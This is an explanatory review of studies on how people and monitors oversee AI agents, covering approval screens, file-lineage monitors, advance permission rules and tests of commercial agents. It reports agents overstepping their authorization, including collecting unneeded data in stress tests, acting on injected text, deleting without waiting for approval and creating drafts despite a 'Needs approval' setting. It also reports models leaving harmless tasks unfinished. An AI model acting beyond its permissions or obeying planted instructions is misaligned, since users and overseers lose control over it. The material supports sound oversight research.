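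Sending the file breaks the restriction because of what went into it several steps earlier, so a reviewer who looks only at this request will find nothing wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and "report.csv" is a plausible name for a file of totals. Even a digest that tied the approval to this exact file would guarantee only that the auditor received the file the reviewer approved.

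The researchers call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognize only by relating the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as an email to someone the user has ruled out, is visible in the request itself.

Cumulative violations can also happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day each stay within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test in which the most capable models exceeded their authorization in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting data they didn't need. The test deliberately offered tempting shortcuts, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Still, data collected this way could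 easily end up in a later attachment.

A running total would catch the three purchases. A rule is harder to write for an example in *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), in which a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for a client. According to one page, the hot tub is at 40 °C. According to another, the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. When annotators saw single pages from the harmful versions of such tasks, they flagged 2 of 144.

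### What the screen shows

The ledger screen has four parts:

- **The restriction.** The user's original words appear at the top.
- **The exact action.** The tool, the file and the recipient come from the system's own record, as on a trusted display.
- **The combined consequence.** A statement just above the decision buttons connects the action to the earlier steps that matter.
- **The evidence.** The screen highlights the recorded events behind that statement, and the reviewer can open them.

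In the invoice case, the reviewer reads in the statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. Nothing in the statement identifies this as a violation, so the reviewer has to compare it with "summary totals only" and decide whether it is one.

The joint statement therefore combines the restriction the user wrote at the start, a program's description of the action and its consequence, and the permission the reviewer gives with a click. Nobody retypes anything, so the experiment tests the effect of reading the restriction rather than restating it.

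### Tracing a file back to its sources

To write the consequence statement, the system needs to know what the agent made each file from. A recorder logs the tool calls that the agent actually issues, with their arguments and effects. A second program, the lineage tracker, keeps a list of sources for every file. If the agent reads inputs z₁ to zₖ and writes a new file z′, the new file inherits at least all of their sources:

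L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

If the agent copies report.csv to final.csv, the sources of final.csv still include the invoice table. To be safe, the rule also counts inputs that the agent read but may not have used.

A list of sources isn't enough to decide the auditor's case, because a legitimate file of totals comes from the same raw rows as a forbidden copy. The monitor, the program that compares an action with the user's restriction, therefore has to check how the agent made the file. A record showing that the agent added up the rows, rather than copied them, is evidence that the file meets the "summary totals only" restriction.

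The monitor gives one of three verdicts before an action with outside consequences:

| Verdict | When the monitor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The record is too incomplete to work out the effect | The attachment came from a tool that the recorder doesn't cover |
| Violation | The effect breaks the restriction | The attachment contains copied invoice rows |
| Allowed | Neither of these applies | The attachment contains recorded totals |

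In a test without human reviewers, the researchers connected these verdicts to a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each carried out 120 tasks containing text meant to redirect them. The gate reduced the number of runs in which the model completed an unauthorized action from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. It also stopped each agent from finishing 4 of 120 legitimate tasks that it had completed without the gate.

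On a separate set of 120 violating actions, the monitor flagged 107 (89.2%), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It flagged 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. When the researchers removed the tracker's links between files, the monitor flagged 48 of the cumulative violations.

The monitor depends on a good record of events. When some events were missing, blocking every unknown case left only 76.7% of legitimate tasks completed. Missing events may be the biggest practical obstacle, since many companies use tools that don't report everything they do.

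Even a complete record of one run can't reveal every violation. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it proposes 10 o'clock if the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and 11 o'clock if the slot is a confidential interview. Either proposal is harmless alone, and the leak is visible only when someone compares the two runs. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time cannot detect any violation of this kind without also raising false alarms.

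Tracking does work for disclosures that add up within a run. In another calendar task, one agent disclosed more than the user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked each action against the task's purpose reduced that number to 20, and a guard that added up what the agent had already disclosed reduced it to zero. A second agent never disclosed too much, with or without a guard.

### Eighty people and four screens

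The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each screen to 20 of them. After two practice requests, each person approved or denied 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps that involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
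|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The same, with the exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log | The exact action, the user's restriction and every event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw more also refused more legitimate requests, so general caution may explain part of the fall in unsafe approvals. It can't explain all of it, because unsafe approvals fell by 31 points between the plain prompt and the ledger, while legitimate approvals fell by only 6. The share of correct decisions rose from 68.3% to 80.8%.

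The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them measures the effect of how those facts were arranged. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all. If the true difference is about 8 points, an experiment would need roughly 460 unsafe requests per screen, instead of 120, for an 80% chance of detecting it, and still more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

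The ledger was also about five seconds faster than the log, although the interval for that difference nearly reaches zero. People rated both screens as more work than the plain prompt on a standard workload questionnaire, giving the log 44.3, the ledger 43.0 and the plain prompt 27.3.

If the ledger helps by connecting the steps, it should help mainly with cumulative violations. People approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the ledger, compared with 29 of 80 with the log. But the difference in approval rate was almost as large for local violations (7 of 40 compared with 10 of 40), where the reviewer has little to connect. These numbers are too small to show whether the consequence statement or just a clearer layout made the difference.

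On both screens, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. The researchers suggest that one statement may be too short to explain a chain that runs through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

### How much came from repeating the restriction

The experiment can't isolate the effect of repeating the user's restriction. The restriction first appears on the log screen, which also adds the event history, so either addition could have caused the fall from 43.3% to 32.5%. The ledger quotes the restriction more prominently, but it also changes the rest of the layout.

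In the invoice example, the history and the restriction are each of little use alone. A reviewer who sees only the history learns that the file contains raw rows but has no reason to object. A reviewer who sees only the restriction, "summary totals only", doesn't know what is in report.csv, though they might be prompted to open it. If the restriction forbids a recipient instead, the restriction and the address should be enough to spot a violation.

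An experiment could separate the two effects by showing the exact action to four groups. The first group would see only the action, the second would also see the restriction, the third would also see the history, and the fourth would see all three. The exact-action and log screens already cover the first and fourth groups, so the experiment would need only two new screens.

Such an experiment should also include people who wrote the restriction themselves. The volunteers reviewed requests from a fixed set of scenarios, so the restriction wasn't theirs. Someone who typed "summary totals only" that morning may still remember it and gain less from seeing it again than someone who typed it a week earlier.

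The evidence that explicit restrictions help programs is better. When the researchers stopped the ledger's monitor from comparing actions with the user's restriction, the monitor caught 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that one sentence about scope made models much better at checking permissions.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect on the agents that carry out the work. The general-purpose models they tested, excluding those from OpenAI and Anthropic, made harmful bookings or took similar actions in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs when they had to combine the information on the pages on their own. When the user's instruction stated the hazard in one sentence, the range was 1.1% to 22.0%. The OpenAI and Anthropic models stayed at or below 3.6% even without that sentence, but most of them also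 left many harmless tasks unfinished. The sentence stating the hazard resembles the ledger's consequence statement more than its quoted restriction, because it puts the facts together. It is also an instruction to a model, and people may respond differently to a line on an approval screen.

### A thousand requests

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, presumably a far higher share than most users see. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and reviewers approve each type at the same rate as the volunteers. With the plain prompt, they would approve 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 unsafe requests and refuse 990 × 0.083 ≈ 82 legitimate ones. The table gives the same calculation for all four screens, with the median time multiplied by 1,000.

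| Screen | Unsafe requests approved, of 10 | Legitimate requests refused, of 990 | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.5 | 82 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact action | 4.3 | 99 | 6.5 hours |
| Log | 3.3 | 124 | 10.7 hours |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 | 9.2 hours |

The ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions than the plain prompt, but it would take 4.7 more hours and lead to 58 more mistaken refusals. That is about an hour and a half and 19 mistaken refusals for each extra unsafe action stopped. Green and colleagues' check took about as much time for each wrong-patient order it prevented. The extra time and refusals seem reasonable if the unsafe action would send a supplier's bank details to a stranger, but not if it would book the wrong meeting room.

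With either screen, about 19 of every 20 refused requests would be legitimate. A company that investigated every refusal as a possible attack would spend most of its time on false alarms.

The monitor could reduce this burden by choosing which requests people see. If it passed on only those it marked as violations or unknowns, at the rates from its own test, reviewers would see about 67 of the 1,000 requests and need about 37 minutes. About 2.9 unsafe actions would go through, including the 0.6 that the monitor missed, and people would refuse only about 8 legitimate requests. Blocking all 67 automatically would let through just 0.6 unsafe actions but would also block 58 legitimate ones. In this arrangement, people help mainly by approving legitimate requests that the monitor flagged. The researchers suggest blocking clear violations and sending only the unknowns to a person.

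All of these figures assume that people behave the same way when violations are rare, which may not be true. In visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they usually raise fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40% or more. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students looking for cancerous blood cells missed 51.1% of them when only one image in ten showed one. Taking a majority vote among seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because most of them were making the same error.

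If reviewers of agents behave like this, they would let through more than the ledger's 2.4 unsafe requests and block fewer than its 140 good ones. Caruso and colleagues explain, however, that in several tasks the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. The students received no such feedback, but they had been told how rare the cells were. Feedback on agents' requests is likely to be lopsided, which would tend to push people toward approving. A user soon notices that a refused email never went out, but may never learn that an approved one contained the wrong data.

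### Reviewers who read an agent's history

People can also review an agent's work after it has finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. The employees saw a standard history of the agent's steps for half of the questions and, for the rest, a new screen that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

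People who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the standard one. But participants judged only two more answers out of 48 correctly with the new screen (77.1% compared with 72.9%). When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new screen (4.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.64).

One possible reason is that the new screen put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent appeared to have met. The marks followed the agent's own reasoning, so requirements it wrongly believed it had met were checked too. The ledger also repeats the user's request, but it takes its facts from a recorder and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. Its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. These design choices may explain the difference between the two studies, but both studies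 are small and they used different tasks.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) also found that confidence was a poor guide. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made a visible check fail, but often missed those that passed the checks, even when they were highly confident. The ledger's consequence statement is an attempt to make such unnoticed problems visible.

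In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice a compromised agent while they are busy with something else. Their 303 participants worked on tasks such as choosing a job candidate, and the researchers asked only afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. Among participants shown only a notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% could explain what was wrong. The share who noticed something rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply and to 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so these differences are only approximate.

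The ledger's volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the plain prompt. But their only job was to approve or deny, and half the requests were unsafe. An ordinary user trying to finish a task is probably more like the people in the study by Li and colleagues.

Interruptions helped most when the problem was easy to check. The share of people who noticed something rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% when they were comparing travel options. This supports placing the evidence next to the decision, as the ledger does. A warning that something may be wrong is less useful if the user has to search through 12 steps to find it.

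Acting before the last step may be more effective. In a study of 48 people, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision was based on a plan, but people's ability to intervene once a problem was visible did not improve as much. In the invoice example, a plan that included the step "copy the invoice rows into report.csv" would let the user object before the file existed. The plan wouldn't help if the agent departed from it after reading the vendor's note.

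The volunteers also never saw a ledger with a mistake, because every consequence statement in the experiment was correct. In real use, the monitor could miss a violation, and the reviewer might then see a reassuring statement that left out the raw rows. The researchers propose a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements. It should also record how many people open the linked events, since the links can't protect a reviewer who doesn't open them.

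## An experiment on permission rules written in advance

The ledger's reviewers decided on each request as it came up. A person can also set permissions before the agent starts, with a rule that covers every action of a certain kind. An open mandate does this for one purchase, while a rule such as "never delete anything" could cover email, files and calendars. If a rule already covers an action, the agent doesn't have to show a prompt that a tired user might approve without reading.

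Phones have used permissions set at installation and permissions requested during use. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why neither suits agents well. Setting permissions at installation requires knowing what an app will need, but an agent works out what it needs during the task. Prompts during use suit an app that needs the user's location once, but an agent may need several pieces of personal data for a single booking.

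### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan tested simple advance rules. For each of four consequences (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data), the user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never". An "allow" rule names a whole class of actions and permits it in one step, and a "never" rule refuses the class. An "ask" rule names the class but leaves the decision until the agent is about to act.

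In August 2026, Yan recruited American adults who did not work in the software industry and analyzed results from 113 of them. Each participant supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for. The experiment involved no real money or messages.

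The participants had one of three permission systems:

- **Per-action approval.** People allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A language model had judged the actions before the study. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, it could not block anything. It let 8 actions run and referred 10 to the person, including all 7 overreach actions.
- **Written rules.** People first chose one rule for each of the four consequences. Five actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside all four and ran automatically.

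The automated review therefore made no dangerous mistakes in this experiment, and a person decided on every overreach action in the first two groups, but a real reviewer would let some of those actions through.

### Fewer prompts and less protection

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
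| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review did (95% interval 3.2 to 25.8). The first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the second did not.

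This result owes little, if anything, to the rules letting more useful work through. People completed 94.1% of the necessary actions with per-action approval and 96.9% with automated review, so there was little room for improvement. Among the participants Yan recruited first, those with rules completed 3.8 percentage points more than the per-action group (0.0 to 7.6) and 0.7 points more than the automated-review group (−1.9 to 3.4).

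Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but after adjustment they saved only 12.9 seconds of total time, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. People in the rules group spent about 98 seconds each answering prompts, so choosing the four rules must have taken them about 31 seconds. Since people would choose rules only once, the saving might be clearer on a second day like this one.

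The weaker protection came mostly from people's own answers. The 35 participants with rules faced 245 overreach actions between them:

| What the rule did | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. Participants still reported feeling in control, about as much as in the other two groups.

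Some of the overreach may have been welcome. A call to the airport to confirm the flight was approved by all 31 participants who were asked about it under their rules and by 88% of those with per-action approval. Excluding that call, people still approved more of the overreach they were asked about under rules (61%) than with per-action approval (32%). They also approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had said, minutes earlier, that the assistant should never take.

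### Why people chose "ask"

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" all four times, so they still had to approve each action individually, except for the five minor actions.

One explanation is that the categories were too broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport, while "allow" would have permitted both. Someone who wanted only the ride had to choose "ask".

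Another possible explanation is that people are reluctant to commit themselves, even when a firm rule would suit them. Reading private data is the best test, because every such action in the simulated day was overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked all of it without blocking any legitimate action, yet 23 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". If everyone had chosen "never" for private data, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40% to 54%. But participants couldn't know when they chose that all of these actions would be overreach, and a real assistant might well need to read a message.

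Answers that participants gave before choosing their rules help to separate the two explanations. Yan had asked each person about two examples in each category, such as a small necessary fee and an optional extra that nobody had requested. The 114 "ask" rules divide as follows:

| Earlier answers to the two examples | Became "ask" rules |
|---|---|
| Two different answers | 53 of 66 |
| "Ask" both times | 51 of 52 |
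| "Allow" both times or "never" both times | 10 of 22 |

The first row fits the complaint about broad categories, since no single rule matched both answers. The last row is the clearest sign of reluctance, because people who had given the same firm answer twice wouldn't make it a rule in nearly half of the cases. But that row accounts for only 10 rules. The middle row fits either explanation, or a preference for deciding each time. Breadth therefore seems to matter more than reluctance, although two examples are weak evidence of what somebody wants in a whole category.

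Software practitioners seem more willing than the participants in Yan's experiment to rule out access entirely, at least in a survey. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% said that they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email and other personal information. In Yan's experiment, 29% chose "never" for private data. The two groups differ in many ways, but it is also easier to tell a researcher "never" than to choose a setting that will stop the assistant. Even so, 22.4% of the practitioners refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each request.

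### Why they then said yes

Broad categories and reluctance explain why participants with rules were still asked to decide, but they don't explain how those participants answered. The per-action group also decided on each action as it came up, and it blocked 60% of the overreach. If participants with rules had answered their prompts the same way, they would have blocked about as much.

Instead, they approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the per-action group and 46.1% with automated review. Their approval rate was the highest of the three for each of the seven actions:

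| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

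Part of the difference comes from who got the prompts. People who chose "never" for private data were no longer asked about actions in that category, so the remaining prompts went to people more inclined to agree. This can't explain all of it, because counting all 31 automatically blocked actions as refusals lowers the approval rate with rules from 67% to 58%, which is still well above 40%. The difference doesn't come from what people had said they wanted, either. When Yan took their earlier answers into account, the gap between rules and automated review was still 19.5 points.

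A third explanation is that people felt the rule had already screened the request. They had set limits and the assistant was working within them, so they may have assumed that any request they saw was reasonable. But an "ask" rule screened nothing, because it sent participants every action in its category, whether or not the task required it. With automated review, participants had read that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so a prompt was a mild warning.

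This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because Yan did not collect people's reasons for approving. Other explanations also fit the results. Someone who has chosen "ask" over "never" may feel that they have agreed in principle, or a page of settings about spending and deleting may make such actions seem like a normal part of the assistant's job.

The three systems also differed in several ways. People with rules had an extra step before the day began, saw a different mix of prompts and thought in terms of categories. Yan acknowledges that the experiment compares whole designs and does not isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

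The way the groups were formed is also a problem. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was small. The original sample shows slightly larger differences (25.0 points from per-action approval and 19.0 from automated review), which is reassuring, but it includes only 16 people with rules, against 34 and 44 in the other groups. Assignment in equal shares would rarely produce such an uneven split. Either the shares were unequal or more people dropped out of the version with the extra step, in which case those who stayed may have been unusually agreeable.

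A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same prompts. Some people would choose "ask" themselves, some would find it already set, and some would see no rules. Half of each group would read, above the buttons, that no rule had checked whether the task needed this action. If that sentence reduced approvals mainly among people with rules, the screening explanation would be much more plausible.

### Narrower rules

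If people choose "ask" mainly because the rules are broad, narrower rules should get more of them to commit. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Their program, ConLeash, offers permissions with limits drawn from the request. When an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices, the user can allow all future searches in that folder. A search of the whole home directory brings up a new prompt.

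Sixteen people used both ConLeash and an ordinary prompt whose "Always Allow" button covered the entire tool. They gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. But they made each choice with a real request in front of them, while Yan's participants had to imagine future requests, so the timing of the choice may have mattered as much as the breadth of the permission.

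Willingness to commit is also not enough, because ConLeash asks the user again when an action crosses the limit, and the narrow rule doesn't protect a person who then approves the overreach. ConLeash has a firmer option, a prohibition in the user's own words that no later click can override. The 16 participants wrote 48 of these, such as "never send the w2 file to others", and the program correctly enforced 45. The other three, written by two participants, were too vague, as in "don't touch my photos". But the researchers had told the participants what needed protecting, while Yan's participants had to work that out themselves.

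Yan suggests that the settings page could show examples of actions that would trigger a prompt under "ask" and estimate how often prompts would appear. After several similar approvals, it could also propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. That would work well for messages to a roommate, but for the actions in this experiment, the proposed rule might permanently allow the overreach.

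### Matching tools to rules

A rule about deletion works only if a program can identify which tools delete things. In the experiment, Yan had determined this by hand for all 18 actions. Outside the experiment, a language model would have to read each tool's name, description and expected arguments, and label the tool with its possible consequences.

Yan compared the model's labels with those of three human annotators. On 100 tools not used to refine its instructions, the model got the full set of labels exactly right for 69.0%. On all 120 tools, it got 72.5% exactly right and identified the main action for 90.0%. Searching each tool's name and description for words like "delete" got 43.3% exactly right and identified the main action for 78.3%.

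The errors matter most for "never" rules. In a simulation, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending its less confident labels to the user reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. Most of the errors remained because the model was confident in the wrong labels. It also labels each tool as a whole, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a general-purpose tool from a dangerous one. Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

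Language models do better at following a rule that names the action. In a side experiment in *DelegationBench*, models from five families received a standing policy along with a task, and they acted without the approval it required in only 2 of 600 cases. That is encouraging, but the policy was in the model's context each time. Summer Yue's instruction to wait probably was not in her agent's context when it began deleting.

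### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Yan's design is one of many. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 systems that let individual users decide what their agents may do. They found three recurring goals:

- **Little work for the user.** Twelve proposals let people write rules in ordinary language, or predict the rules from the request or from past decisions.
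- **Rules with an exact meaning.** Eleven express permissions in a formal notation, so that there is no doubt about what a rule covers.
- **Predictable enforcement.** Twelve enforce the rules without asking an AI model whether an action complies.

No proposal fully achieved all three. Of the twelve that spare the user work, five also have predictable enforcement and two have formal rules, but none has both. These goals are in tension because the easiest way to state a rule is in a loose sentence, which a person or a system must then make exact. Michael and Roesner still think the combination is achievable, because two systems came close. AC4A lets users write rules in ordinary language, but it never defines its formal side precisely and leaves enforcement to code from outside tool makers. PRUDENTIA has formal rules and predictable enforcement but relies on frequent prompts.

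Yan's results suggest that even a system with all three could disappoint. Michael and Roesner count asking the user as predictable enforcement. That is a fair description of the program, which always stops and asks, but the person's answer is much less predictable. Similarly, making four quick choices takes little work, but most of Yan's participants had more work later, when they had to answer prompts.

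In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The products tended to request approval either constantly or hardly at all. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that came under a permission setting, and users could not give it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser, and it opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

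Products that offered something in between usually had a language model approve actions on the user's behalf. Codex at least made this an explicit setting, off by default, although it applied to every tool in the session. Claude's behavior was harder to follow. Users could set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking when that tool was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

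An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that nothing has happened if no prompt appears. The only stricter setting was to block the tool altogether. All five products may have changed since, as Claude's did when auto mode became the default in most of its apps.

Most of the products had a settings page where users could change or withdraw a permission later, but only 6 of the 21 research proposals clearly allowed this. The exception among the products was file access in Claude Cowork. A new session started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored them. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently revoke access only through the operating system's own controls, if it had any, or by uninstalling the app.
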